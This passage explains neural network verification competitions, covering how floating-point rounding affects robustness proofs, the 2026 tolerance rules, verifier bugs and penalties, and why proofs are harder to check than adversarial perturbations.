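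Rounding matters most when an image is only just robust. Ladner and colleagues describe how a perturbation may cause an error when the verifier evaluates the network but not when the reference software does, because the two add numbers in a different order. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could sometimes prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the perturbation to lie exactly inside the ball. If the output meets the condition for an error only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the perturbation earns points, but the perturbation doesn't count against another tool's proof.

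A verifier can avoid some of these problems by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that its intervals always contain the real-number result. For the proof to cover the deployed program, the intervals must also allow for that program's rounding errors. This widens the intervals and slows the proof.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, and α,β-CROWN received one on SoundnessBench. In the scoring, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 vision transformer problems, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. No tool refuted any of these claims, but ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, so its 77 additional proofs are worth checking independently.

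A proof is harder to check than an attack, because checking it may mean repeating the whole verification. Anyone can confirm a damaging perturbation by measuring its size and running the network once. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that write out each step for a separate, simpler program to check, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.
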